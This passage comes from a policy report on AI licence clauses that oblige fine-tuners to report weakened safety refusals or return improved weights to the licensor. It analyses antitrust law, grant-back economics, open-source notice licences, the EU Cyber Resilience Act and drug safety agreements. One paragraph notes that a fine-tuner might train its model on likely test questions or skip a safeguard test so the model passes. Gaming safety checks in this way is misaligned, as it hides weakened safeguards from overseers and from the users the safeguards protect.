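This equals 7 when nothing is shared (γ = 0), rises to 7.2 when γ is 0.2, returns to 7 at 0.4 and falls to 4 when everything is shared (γ = 1). Above 0.4, consumers and even the supplier do worse with the clause than without it. The less efficient manufacturer always gains, while the more efficient one loses if its lead is large enough, which fits the pattern of complaints. The model is very simple, with identical products and a supplier that doesn't compete with its customers. Still, if a licensor passed returned weights to every other fine-tuner, γ would be close to 1, where the clause does the most harm.

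A return duty that covers only models built on one licensed version and ends with the licence would avoid some of what the JFTC disliked, unlike an open-ended duty covering every future derivative. The specimen clause raises much less concern, because the JFTC generally accepts a duty to report what a licensee learns from using the technology, unless the report in effect licenses the licensee's own know-how to the licensor.

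A licensor without a dominant product could still violate Japanese law by abusing a superior bargaining position over a particular trading partner. A small firm that has built its only product on one model, for example, may have little choice but to accept new terms. The JFTC and two other agencies issued guidelines on such conduct in 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Japan antitrust guidelines for IP and data* (2026), the guidelines flag both uncompensated transfers of intellectual property and excessive demands for information. Requiring a fine-tuner to return weights without payment could count as an uncompensated transfer. A reporting duty could be excessive if it covered the fine-tuner's data and training methods as well as its test scores.

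## Effects on innovation and on rivalry between licensor and fine-tuner

Economic models and a small amount of evidence support the competition authorities' worry that grant-backs discourage licensees from improving a technology. But in the models, some licensors would keep their best technology to themselves without a grant-back, leaving licensees with less to improve. A duty to report test scores should have little effect either way, but a licensor that sells competing products could misuse the reports.

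### The boomerang effect

A licensee may learn enough from the licensed technology to invent its successor and make the licensor's product obsolete. Economists call this the boomerang effect. *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing* (Choi, 2002) examines how it influences what licensors are willing to hand over. An earlier working-paper version (Choi, 1999) gives the example of Ampex, which introduced the first commercially viable videotape recorder in 1956 and licensed it widely. Sony was the first to mass-market home video recorders, and by the mid-1980s Japanese firms dominated that market.

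In Choi's model, the licensor has a better and a worse version of its technology. The better version lowers the licensee's production costs, but it also gives the licensee a chance of inventing the next product first. The two firms sell in separate markets, so they compete only over that invention.

A licensor that fears being overtaken could still supply the better version if the contract could specify which version the licensee would receive. The licensor could charge a higher fee to cover its expected loss, and the licensee would pay it because it expects to gain the same amount. But a court can't tell which version the licensor delivered, so once the licensor has the fee, it is tempted to deliver the worse one. A royalty on each unit sold reduces the temptation, because a licensee with better technology sells more and so pays more. But the royalty also raises the price to customers. If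 the royalty needed is too high, the parties settle for the worse version.

Suppose, for illustration, that the next product will be worth 100, split equally between the licensor's and the licensee's markets, and that the better version gives the licensee a 30% chance of inventing that product first. Delivering the better version then costs the licensor 30 on average. With a grant-back, the licensor can sell the product in its own market even if the licensee invents it, so it risks only the licensee's half and the average cost falls to 15. A lower royalty is then enough to compensate the licensor, so some licensors will deliver the better version when they otherwise wouldn't have.

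The clause reduces the licensee's incentive to do research. Without it, the licensee earns 100 if it alone invents the product and 50 if both firms do. If the licensor has an even chance of succeeding, the licensee will spend up to 75 on research. With the clause, it will spend at most 50.

Choi argues that this loss isn't always harmful. In Choi's model, a licensee with the worse version can't invent the next product, so a clause that leads the licensor to deliver the better version produces some research instead of none. The licensor may also do more research when its licensee does less. Even if the licensor would have delivered the better version anyway, the clause can prevent two firms from paying for the same discovery. The clause increases the total value of the research, after costs, if at least about 40% of possible projects would cost less than the whole prize. If fewer would, a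 second independent attempt is worth more than the money saved by avoiding duplication.

Choi calls the welfare results tentative because they depend on the assumption that an invention is worth no more to society than to the firms selling it. A better medical model might benefit patients by far more than clinics pay for it, and losing the research would then be more harmful.

The argument about which version to deliver is weaker for AI models because a licence can identify the exact file of weights and the fine-tuner can test the model on arrival. But the licensor could still withhold training advice or access to the next version, and it might be less likely to do so if it expected to share in the fine-tuner's improvements. Choi also assumes that the licensee can afford any fee. A small fine-tuner often can't, so it might reasonably offer a share in its improvements instead of cash.

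### Improvements that can stand alone

Whether a licensor needs a grant-back also depends on whether the licensee can use its improvement without the original technology. *Grantbacks, Territorial Restraints, and Innovation* (Ambashi, Régibeau and Rockett, 2019) models a licensee that can pay a fixed cost to make a more valuable product. If the product still needs the original technology, the licensee keeps paying royalties, so the improvement poses little risk to the licensor. The two firms then leave out the grant-back because it would only discourage a profitable improvement. If the improvement works without the original technology, the licensee can stop paying royalties, and the licensor may refuse to license at all unless it gets a grant-back.

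The European Commission's 2004 guidelines took nearly the opposite view, treating grant-backs as more harmful when the improvement could be used without the licensed technology. The Commission dropped the distinction in 2014. Ambashi and colleagues think it was right to distinguish the two cases but wrong about which was more harmful.

Fine-tuned weights usually depend on the original model for most of what they can do. As long as the licence applies to the derivative model, the licensor can keep collecting its fee, so it has a weak case for needing the weights back. But the fine-tuner could use its training data and methods on another developer's model. A licensor worried about being overtaken would therefore have more reason to ask for the data and methods, which are also what the fine-tuner would least like to give up.

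In both economic models, the licensor does not sell in the licensee's market, so the models provide little evidence about a licensor that could take the returned weights and sell them to the same clinics.

### Evidence from patent licences

*Licensing Fosters Rapid Innovation!* (Leone and Reichstein, 2012) compared firms with and without a technology licence. The licensees invented faster, but a grant-back clause cancelled this advantage. The clause did not have that effect on licensees that were unfamiliar with the technology, although licensing also sped up these firms less. This is possibly because a licensor that expects to share in the improvements has a reason to help an inexperienced licensee make them.

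The study concerns the speed of invention, not its value. Companies also don't choose their contract terms at random. *Evading the Boomerang Effect* (Laursen, Moreira and colleagues, 2017) covers 397 patented technologies licensed in the US pharmaceutical industry between 1984 and 2004, with 81 licensors and 117 licensees. Only 66 of the technologies (17%) came with a grant-back. The clause was more likely when the technology was close to the licensor's main field of research or when both firms worked in the same sector, and less likely when the technology was close to the licensee's main field. The kind of deal, and not only the clause, may therefore partly explain why licensees with grant-backs invented more slowly.

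Laursen and colleagues also found very little correlation between royalty rates and grant-backs. This finding does not support the simpler version of Choi's model, which predicts that grant-backs will appear only alongside royalties.

It is unclear how common grant-backs are outside pharmaceuticals. Choi reports that 43% of licensing agreements include them, citing a 1983 study by Caves and colleagues. Ambashi and colleagues give the same figure but cite Cockburn (2007), so both may be repeating a single old estimate.

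None of this evidence comes from AI. A drug patent can be valuable for many years, but a fine-tuned model may be obsolete within months, so being first probably matters more to a fine-tuner than to a drug company. If so, a duty to deliver the model before launch would discourage fine-tuners more than the patent studies suggest.

### An improvement that costs 6 and earns 10

Suppose the firm that makes the medical assistant can improve it for €600,000 and expects to earn €1 million from the improvement over 20 months. If it has no duty to report or return the change to the licensor, it expects to gain €400,000, so it goes ahead.

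If fine-tuners only have to report changes, testing and paperwork might cost the firm 0.2. If the licensor doesn't sell to clinics, the firm still gains 3.8. If the licensor does sell to clinics, advance notice could help it prepare a competing version sooner. Say that version cuts the firm's earnings from 0.5 a month to 0.25 for the last four of the 20 months. The firm then loses 1 in all, and its gain falls to 2.8, which is still enough for it to go ahead.

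A non-exclusive return duty lets the licensor sell the improved model too. The firm loses nothing if the licensor sells only to customers the firm would never have reached. If they split the same clinics evenly at the old price, the firm earns 5, which doesn't cover the 6 it would spend on the improvement, so it won't make it. To break even, the firm would need to keep at least 60% of the earnings from those clinics, and price competition would make that harder.

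If an exclusive return duty bars the firm from using its own improvement, the firm earns nothing from it unless the licensor pays. Suppose the improvement costs the firm 6 and could earn the licensor 10. The licensor could pay 7, and both would gain. But the licensor has to commit to that price before the firm starts work. Otherwise, once the firm has spent the 6, it might accept 2 rather than get nothing, and a firm that foresees this won't start.

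| Duty | Firm receives | Gain after costs | Does it improve the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Report, licensor not a rival | 10 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Report, licensor a rival | 9 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Non-exclusive return, separate customers | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Non-exclusive return, same customers | 5 | −1 | No |
| Exclusive return, no payment | 0 | −6 | No |
| Exclusive return, 7 agreed beforehand | 7 | 1 | Yes |

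A licensor that would not license the model without a return duty could often charge a fee instead. If it expects to lose 3 in sales to the improved assistant, any fee between 3 and 4 leaves both sides better off than no licence. If it expects to lose more than 4, no fee will work. A return duty that makes the firm lose 1 won't work either, because the firm won't make the improvement.

A return duty could apply only to models that fail a safeguard test. The firm would then pay up to 5 to avoid failing, because failing would turn a gain of 4 into a loss of 1. It might spend the money on restoring the model's refusals, as the licensor wants. It might also train the model on likely test questions, or find a reason not to run the test. A reporting duty makes cheating less tempting because the firm loses less by failing.

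### How a rival could misuse a report

A report can reveal more than the fine-tuner intends. Scores broken down by type of question suggest what the model is for. Release plans may name customers as well as dates. If the licensor asks why the model refuses fewer requests, a useful answer will probably describe the training data and how the fine-tuner used it.

A licensor with its own medical assistant could offer the same clinics a discount shortly before the firm's launch, or copy a feature it had not thought of itself. It could also raise the licence fee at renewal, knowing how much the firm depended on the model. The firm would struggle to prove that the licensor had used its report, because a well-run competitor might have done the same things without it. Fine-tuners that expect such treatment will report as little as the contract allows.

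The obvious protection for fine-tuners is to limit how the licensor can use their reports. The contract could allow use only to investigate and repair safeguards and to warn others. If worded broadly enough, this limit would reduce the reports' safety value only slightly. A clause that allowed only "evaluation of the reported model", for example, would stop the licensor from correcting the same weakness in its next release. The larger problem is that people can't forget what they have read, and an outsider can rarely tell whether a report influenced a business decision. In hosted fine-tuning, where the licensor can already see the customer's data, limits on use would be worth having even without a reporting duty.

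A licensor can make fine-tuners' reports harder to misuse by sending them only to safety staff who don't work on products or sales. Merging companies often do something similar with "clean teams", small groups that can see the other company's sensitive information but can't take part in competing decisions. However, the people best able to repair a model are often those who train it, and they also build the competing product. The safety staff could describe the fault to them without naming the firm ("training on blunt medical dialogues weakens refusals about overdoses"), but if only two customers work in medicine, the product team will guess which one reported it. A small licensor may also have too few staff to separate these roles.

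Delaying the report until after launch fully protects the launch date, but then nobody can intervene before the public uses the model. Suppose the medical assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous request. If the firm reports 30 days after launch, the model will already have received 300 such requests. If refusals have fallen from 96% to 86%, as in the earlier example, it will have answered about 30 more of them than the original model would have. It would be better for the firm to send the scores at once and the commercial details later.

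Sending reports to a neutral recipient, such as a body with no competing product, removes most of the temptation to misuse them. But the recipient can't correct the licensor's model, and the licensor and fine-tuner have to send every question through it.

American health care offers a precedent for combining such protections. From 1996, the Justice Department and the FTC ordinarily did not challenge surveys of prices and wages among health care providers if a third party ran them and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. Similar rules would work for publishing general trends in how fine-tuning damages safeguards, but would be nearly useless for a warning about one model about to go on sale.

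### One licensor or several

A licensor that adopts a reporting clause on its own still competes with developers that don't have one. Suppose the medical firm could switch to another developer's model with no reporting duty, but adapting that model would cost an extra 1. The firm would switch, because it would gain 3 after that cost, compared with 2.8 if it stayed and reported to a rival. The Allen Institute for AI had a similar reason for releasing OLMo without a reporting duty.

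If several leading developers adopted the same clause together, the firm would have no better alternative. This is the safety argument for joint adoption, but it is also the competition argument against it, because fine-tuners could no longer use one developer's offer to negotiate better terms from another. The risk to competition would be much greater if the developers agreed on a return duty. With the figures above, a non-exclusive return duty imposed by one licensor would only lead the firm to choose another, whereas a joint one could prevent the improvement from being made at all.

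A licensor may be able to avoid this problem by protecting the reports. If it keeps them from its sales staff and the duty reduces the fine-tuner's payoff by only 0.2, the fine-tuner gains 3.8 by staying and has no reason to switch. A licensor that fine-tuners trust has less need for its competitors to adopt the same clause.

Developers can end up with similar clauses without an agreement if one publishes its licence and another independently decides to copy the clause. The legal risk rises when they make promises to each other, for example that each will adopt the clause if the rest do. It rises further if they share fine-tuners' reports, because several competitors would then see a fine-tuner's plans.

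### The withdrawn guidelines and the slowdown lawsuit

American companies have had little official guidance on such agreements since the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their collaboration guidelines in December 2024. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". The agencies took comments on possible replacements until 24 April 2026. In that inquiry, the Justice Department listed information and data sharing among the practices that might need more guidance. The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they do not appear to have published a replacement since.

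The withdrawal may matter less to the largest AI developers than the complaints suggest. The old guidelines offered a general safety zone only to collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market, and the leading developers' combined share would probably have exceeded that limit. The guidelines would still have shown them how the agencies intended to analyse an agreement between them.

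In September 2026 four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in federal court in California, seeking to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. Leaders of the other three companies publicly said they agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories about the competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.

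The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to the companies replacing competition with a private agreement. They will have to prove that such an agreement existed, and public approval of an essay is weaker evidence than a signed commitment or a change in several companies' release schedules.

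The suit is only partly relevant to a reporting clause. Unlike a promise to develop AI more slowly, a promise to collect test scores doesn't limit what customers can buy. But a court could treat a reporting agreement similarly if developers also agreed to delay every reported model, or to withhold their next release until fine-tuners complied. The suit also gives developers reason to be careful about how they adopt a common clause, since a series of public endorsements on one day could itself become evidence of an agreement.

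Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one before starting work. A waiver now looks unlikely. Huamani also reports that Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that it thinks they want protection from competitors.

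### When joint safety reporting could be lawful

Developers may not need an antitrust exemption for something as limited as safety reports. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official has said that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. This suggests that the details of a proposal would matter, though it is not approval.

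American courts do not weigh public safety against harm to competition, so developers would do better to argue that a narrow agreement restricts very little. They could agree on a common safeguard test and a format for reporting the results, leaving out prices, customers and launch dates. Each would receive reports only from its own fine-tuners, decide for itself how to respond, and remain free to drop the clause. A common test could even help competition a little, since a firm that used several developers' models would have to learn only one procedure.

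The agreement becomes much harder to defend if the developers also decide together how to punish a fine-tuner that doesn't report. If every leading developer refused to license to the medical firm, the firm could lose its business over a late report, and the developers would have removed a competitor from the market for medical assistants. Yet without a joint penalty, a firm that loses one licence for failing to report can apply to another developer.

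Developers with a definite plan could test this reasoning before acting on it by requesting a business review from the Justice Department, which would state whether it currently expects to challenge the proposed conduct. The Department's answer would not stop a private suit like the one over the slowdown, but requesting a review would at least require the developers to set out exactly what information they would collect and who would see it.

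## Duties to report changes upstream in open-source software and product safety

Some open-source licences and product-safety rules are closer to a reporting duty than patent grant-backs are, because they require people to pass on information about a change or a fault. Programmers call an original project "upstream" and the people who build on it "downstream", so a fine-tuner that reports to its licensor is reporting upstream. Only a handful of open-source licences have required upstream reports, and Apple, the best-known company to try this, soon dropped the requirement. But the European Union will require upstream reports of security flaws from December 2027, and drug companies have long exchanged safety reports with their licensors.

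### Copyleft

The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the programmer Richard Stallman first published in 1989. Anyone may modify a GPL program and keep the result private, but those who distribute a modified version must license it on the same terms and make sure that recipients "receive or can get the source code", the text that programmers edit.

A company that sells routers running a modified GPL program must give its customers the source code, but it needn't send the changes to the program's author or tell the author that the new version exists. The author often gets the changes anyway, since any customer may publish them. If the company uses the modified program only in its own offices, it needn't share the source code with anyone. This was deliberate. Stallman (1999) told a mailing list that privacy had been one of his goals in designing the GPL.

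An AI licensor would learn little about safeguards from a copyleft term. If a fine-tuner publishes its weights, the licensor can already download and test them, provided it knows they exist. If the fine-tuner keeps the weights in-house, copyleft requires nothing. If it sells the model to a few clinics, for example, copyleft would let the clinics pass the model on to the licensor, but they would have no particular reason to.

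### Licences that required contact with the author

In March 1999 Apple released parts of its operating system under the first Apple Public Source License. The license (Apple 1999) let anyone modify the code, but anyone who "deployed" a modified version had to keep its source code public for at least 12 months and "notify Apple and other third parties" of how to obtain it, using a form on Apple's website. Deployment included any use within a company except research and development, so a firm that altered the code to run its own payroll had to publish the alteration and report it.

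Apple also received a permanent, royalty-free right to use, modify and sublicense everyone's changes. The licence therefore combined reporting, publication of the work and a non-exclusive grant-back. It ended automatically for anyone who broke a term and did not fix the breach within 30 days of becoming aware of it.

Within days, three prominent developers, Perens, Akkerman and Jackson, objected in *The Apple Public Source License* that if Apple ever ceased to exist, nobody could comply with the notice term, and so nobody could lawfully use a modified version. They suggested that people should only have to post their changes on a public website. Their other main complaint was that Apple could end people's rights whenever someone made an unproven claim that the code infringed a patent.

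Stallman had a more basic objection to the Apple licence's notice requirement. *The Problems of the Apple License* called it "central control", because everyone who used a modified version had to report to one organisation. It listed the requirement as one of three "fatal flaws", along with the duty to publish private changes and Apple's power to revoke the licence. Stallman seems to have been less sure that the notice requirement was fatal. His mailing-list message *Apple and Open Source* (1999) said that a duty to publish unreleased changes violated "an essential privacy right", but that a duty to notify one party when releasing a modified version was "perhaps not fatal", though he had "a bad feeling about it". Chalmers reported at the time that Stallman also disliked the rights Apple received in other people's changes but did not count them among the fatal flaws.

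Apple relaxed its licence in stages. In version 1.1, Apple told people to "inform others" through the same form, "if available", which covered the possibility that the company might disappear. According to the GNU Project's *The Problems with older versions of the Apple Public Source License (APSL)*, version 1.2 of January 2001 fixed two of the three flaws but still required organisations to publish versions they used only internally. Version 2.0 limited the publication duty to external deployment, and the Free Software Foundation (FSF) then accepted the licence as free. Apple therefore dropped the duty to contact it before the duty to publish internal changes, even though Stallman had thought the publication duty was worse. Apple probably found the notice easier to give up because it could find published changes with a search engine.

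The Norwegian company Trolltech used a different approach for Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs. Its Q Public License covers programs that link to the licensed software. Anyone who distributes such a program without making it available to the general public "must supply" a copy if the original developer asks for one. The developer has to know about the program before it can ask, so the clause does little to reveal unknown changes. But most users never have to do anything, which makes this a much lighter burden than Apple's.

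Trolltech later offered Qt under the GPL as well, mainly because Qt's existing licence was incompatible with the GPL, which had caused years of trouble for a popular free desktop built on Qt. The duty to supply copies doesn't seem to have been decisive. It did matter for OCaml, a programming language from the French research institute INRIA. After developers at Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, complained about the terms of OCaml's compiler, INRIA added an exception that released users from the duty.

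The Reciprocal Public License was at least as demanding as Apple's first version. Its author, the software company Technical Pursuit, wanted to stop businesses from benefiting privately from shared code, so the licence required them to publish changes they used internally and to notify the original developer. The Free Software Foundation rejects the licence because of both requirements and because it limits what people can charge for a copy. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used list of open-source licences, approved it, but few projects have adopted it.

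### The desert island and the dissident

Debian's contributors judge licence terms partly by a thought experiment called the desert island test, in which a castaway has a solar-powered computer but cannot send messages. A free licence must let the castaway modify the software and share it with others on the island. A duty to send changes to the author fails this test, even if it applies only on request, because the castaway might receive the request but be unable to answer it.

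In the dissident test, someone living under a totalitarian government wants to share a modified program with fellow dissidents without revealing who changed it or that the group has it. Any duty to send the changes to anyone outside the group would endanger them. The GPL passes both tests because it requires people to give source code only to those who receive the program.

Both tests are rules of thumb that do not appear in Debian's formal guidelines. The castaway is the less troubling case for an AI licence, because no licensor would sue a castaway and a clause could excuse people who are unable to report. The dissident poses a real problem if, for example, a developer has trained its model to avoid politically sensitive subjects and the dissident fine-tunes it to discuss them. If the licence counted that avoidance as a safeguard, the specimen clause would require the dissident to send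 the company test results and release plans. The named safeguard test should therefore cover only serious harms, such as help with weapons. Accepting anonymous reports would also help, although the licensor could then not ask questions or tell who had failed to report.

Ai2's Derivative Impact Reports, which required a full legal name, would have failed both tests. A reporting duty is much less of a problem in a negotiated licence, because the licensor already knows who the fine-tuner is. The tests matter mainly for public downloads, where a reporting duty would probably disqualify the licence from being called open source.

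### Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Manufacturers often build these products from other people's components, many of them open source. Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component to "report the vulnerability to the person or entity manufacturing or maintaining the component". The manufacturer must also fix the vulnerability in its own product and, if it has developed a modification to do so, share the relevant code or documentation upstream.

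Suppose a company makes a thermostat that uses a free encryption library, and its engineers find a flaw in the library that lets strangers read the thermostat's messages. The company has to tell the library's maintainers and send them any patch it has written, but it doesn't have to send the rest of the thermostat's software.

Lawmakers later added the duty to share the fix. The corresponding paragraph of the European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) required only a report to the maintainer. Legislation, like licences, can therefore treat reporting and return as separate duties. Here lawmakers required both, but limited the return duty to the fix.

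Article 13(6) does not apply yet. The Act's main obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. A separate duty to inform the authorities of severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting began on 11 September 2026. Under this duty, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. These reports go to national response teams and ENISA, whereas Article 13(6) reports go to the maintainer. The 30 days in the specimen clause seem long by comparison, though a weakened safeguard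 that nobody has yet abused is less urgent than an attack in progress.

### Licensing the fix and finding a maintainer

The short text of Article 13(6) left manufacturers unsure whether they have to license their fixes, on what terms, and what to do if the project has vanished or its maintainers never reply. In *Upstreaming patches and the Cyber Resilience Act*, Huehn, who writes about open-source compliance, describes a room full of lawyers debating these questions.

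The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) answered most of these questions. A manufacturer should share a fix for an open-source component in a way compatible with the component's licence, for example under the same licence or one that lets the maintainer distribute the fix under the component's own. The manufacturer doesn't have to persuade the maintainer to accept the fix. It also doesn't have to report if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer has made its own copy (a "fork") and no longer relies on the original project for new versions or security fixes. Huehn notes in *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches* that the draft did not address whether a company that publishes its fix for an abandoned project takes on the duties of an open-source "steward",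 though he thinks it probably doesn't.

The Commission published the final, non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026) records the guidance's publication in the EU's Official Journal on 17 November. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the additions include that manufacturers should use the maintainer's own reporting channels where these exist, particularly if early disclosure of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, and that they needn't report a vulnerability if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it. An AI licensor could usefully copy both rules. The first would keep a list of unusually compliant models out of public view, and the second would spare fine-tuners from reporting a weakness that the licensor had already announced.

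Some of the other rules transfer less well. The draft guidance requires manufacturers to report only flaws in the component itself, not those that arise from combining it with other code. Models that lose refusals usually do so because of the fine-tuner's own training, so an equivalent rule would not require the medical firm in the earlier example to report. The Commission encourages manufacturers to tell the maintainer when integration reveals something about the component that was hard to see in isolation, but does not require it. The exemption for forks would also excuse many fine-tuners, because a firm that adapts a model once and never takes another version no longer relies on the licensor. A firm that repeats its fine-tuning on each new release would not be exempt.

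Article 13(6) itself also seems unlikely to cover weakened refusals, because the Act concerns weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. A model that obeys instructions hidden in a web page might have such a weakness, but one that answers blunt questions about overdoses probably doesn't. Many AI models reach users only remotely, and Addleshaw Goddard says the Act excludes such software unless it supports the functions of a covered product. The draft guidance mentions the overlap with the AI Act only as a possible subject for later guidance.

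### Readiness

Many companies are not ready for the Act. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 843 people from early 2026. Two thirds were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Act, up from 62% a year earlier. Among manufacturers, 41% expected to comply fully by December 2027 and 39% didn't know when they would. The foundation found respondents through its subscribers, partner communities and social media. They probably follow software policy more closely than most, so the industry as a whole may be further behind.

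Some of the survey's findings are relevant to Article 13(6), although it had no question specifically about that provision. About half of manufacturers (51%) relied passively on upstream projects for security fixes. Only 32% produced a list of software components for every product, and a company without such a list may not know whom to tell about a flaw. Technical standards are also arriving late. The first European standard supporting the Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

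Maintainers may also struggle to handle more reports. Lawson found that published vulnerabilities across more than 12,000 open-source projects rose 394% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and suggests AI-based analysis may be one cause. A law that produces more reports does little for a volunteer who already can't keep up with them, unless the reports include fixes. A large AI developer has more staff than a volunteer project, but it could face a similar backlog if thousands of fine-tuners had to report.

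### Drug safety agreements

Drug companies often license a medicine to other firms that sell it in particular countries. Each firm hears from doctors and patients about adverse events, which are medical problems that occur after someone takes the drug, whether or not the drug caused them. The licensor and licensee therefore sign a pharmacovigilance agreement, or safety data exchange agreement. It specifies which reports they must share with each other and how quickly, who keeps the central database, and who informs each regulator.

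Drug companies' licensing contracts require licensees to pass on reports of adverse events because regulators hold the companies responsible. In the United States, the company that holds a drug's approval must report adverse events that are both serious and unexpected to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days. Another firm named on the label as manufacturer, packer or distributor has its own duty to report, but can meet it by sending serious cases to the approval holder within five days. In the EU, companies must report serious suspected reactions to regulators within 15 days and others within 90 days. A licensor that holds the approval would miss these deadlines if its licensees kept reports to themselves.

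Pooling the reports also makes rare side effects easier to find. Suppose a drug causes a side effect in one patient in 5,000, and five companies each sell it to 4,000 patients. Each company would expect to see fewer than one case and might dismiss a single case as chance. Together, they would expect four. An AI licensor might similarly notice that several unrelated fine-tuning projects had weakened the same refusals. That pattern would be harder to interpret than repeated reports about the same drug, though, because each fine-tuner has a different model.

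A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the reports. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports at Roche that the company had not assessed for suspected adverse reactions. The reports came from a support programme for American patients, and about 15,000 of them concerned patients who had died, though not necessarily because of a drug. The inspectors found the backlog because they had the power to visit the company and examine its records. A fine-tuner whose licensor ignored its reports would have no inspector with such powers to turn to.

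### Triggers, recipients, enforcement and gains

The table compares these precedents with the specimen clause.

| Precedent | What triggers the duty | Who receives the information | Who enforces it | What the reporter gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | Distributing a modified program | The program's recipients | Copyright holders | Use of the program |
| Apple's first licence | Using or distributing a modified version, except for research | Apple and the public | Apple | Use of the program, but nothing from the notice |
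| Q Public License | A request for a program that isn't public | The original developer | The original developer | Use of the software, but nothing from supplying a copy |
| Article 13(6) | Finding a flaw in a component | The maintainer | National authorities | Possibly less work maintaining the fix |
| Drug safety agreement | Learning of an adverse event | The other company, then regulators | Regulators, and the companies under their contract | Help in meeting its own duties, and other firms' data |
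| Specimen clause | A test score that falls by more than the margin | The licensor | The licensor | Possibly advice on repairs |

Article 13(6) and drug safety agreements, like the specimen clause, require no report from someone who never looks for a problem. The Cyber Resilience Act reduces this weakness by separately requiring manufacturers to test and review their products regularly. The open-source licences avoid it because they require notice of changes to a program, and a developer always knows when it has made one. But because a change alone triggers these notices, they contain no information about safety.

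A public authority can enforce Article 13(6) and the drug-reporting rules even if the recipient doesn't care about getting the report. Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To enforce a licence, an open-source author has to notice the breach and pay for a lawsuit. Courts have enforced such licences, but the prospect of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent to a fine-tuner whose change nobody can see.

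Reporting fixes upstream can save software manufacturers considerable money. If a manufacturer keeps a fix to itself, it has to reapply the fix every time the component changes. Lawson estimates that the average organisation spends about $258,000 in labour per release cycle maintaining 86 private forks, or $3,000 per fork. Most of that work disappears once the maintainer accepts the fix, so a company could choose to report even without the threat of a fine. Drug companies also gain from reporting, since each receives safety data that it couldn't collect alone. Apple's notice, by contrast, saved its users nothing, which may be one reason they resented it.

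### Sharing a fix and admitting a removal

A company that reports a flaw in somebody else's component loses little and may even earn some credit for finding it. But a fine-tuner under the specimen clause has to report a fault in its own product, usually one it caused, and customers, regulators or rivals could hold the report against it. In this respect, a weakened safeguard is more like an adverse drug event than a software flaw, and drug companies report adverse events mainly because the law requires them to.

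A licensor can also do less with a report than a software maintainer can with a patch. The maintainer can add a good patch to the next release, making every user who updates safer. A licensor that learns of the medical firm's weakened refusals has nothing to add to its own model and can only investigate, advise the firm and warn others. The report is also more dangerous if it leaks. A published fix reveals a flaw to attackers but lets users close it, while a published report of a weakened safeguard reveals the weakness without repairing it.

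The difference is smaller when the fault lies partly in the original model. If harmless training on medical dialogues, on school maths and on customer emails each weakens the same refusals, the licensor's safeguard was probably fragile. The fine-tuners are then reporting something much like a flaw in a component, which the licensor can fix for everyone in the next version.

A fine-tuner may also have a fix to share. Suppose the medical firm restores its model's refusals by adding 200 examples of refused requests to its training data. It could send the licensor those examples and a note on how it used them, without sharing the patients' dialogues or its other improvements. A return duty limited to such repairs, like the one in Article 13(6), would burden the firm far less than handing over its weights. The examples might not work on another model, and a firm that spent heavily developing them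 could fairly ask for payment.

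## Whether courts would enforce a reporting clause

An American court would probably enforce the specimen clause against a company that had signed it, though the licensor might recover little money. The licensor could struggle even to show that it has a contract with a stranger who downloaded the model. Developers have barely tested such terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, even against clear violations.

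Suppose the medical firm runs the safeguard test, sees that refusals have fallen by more than the margin, and launches the model without telling anyone. Six months later, a former employee gives the licensor the scores. The licensor can prove this breach because the firm ran the test. If the firm had never tested its model, the claim would be much weaker. Judges can fill small gaps in a contract, such as when the 30 days begin, but would be reluctant to add a duty to test that the parties left out.

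### Copyright in model weights

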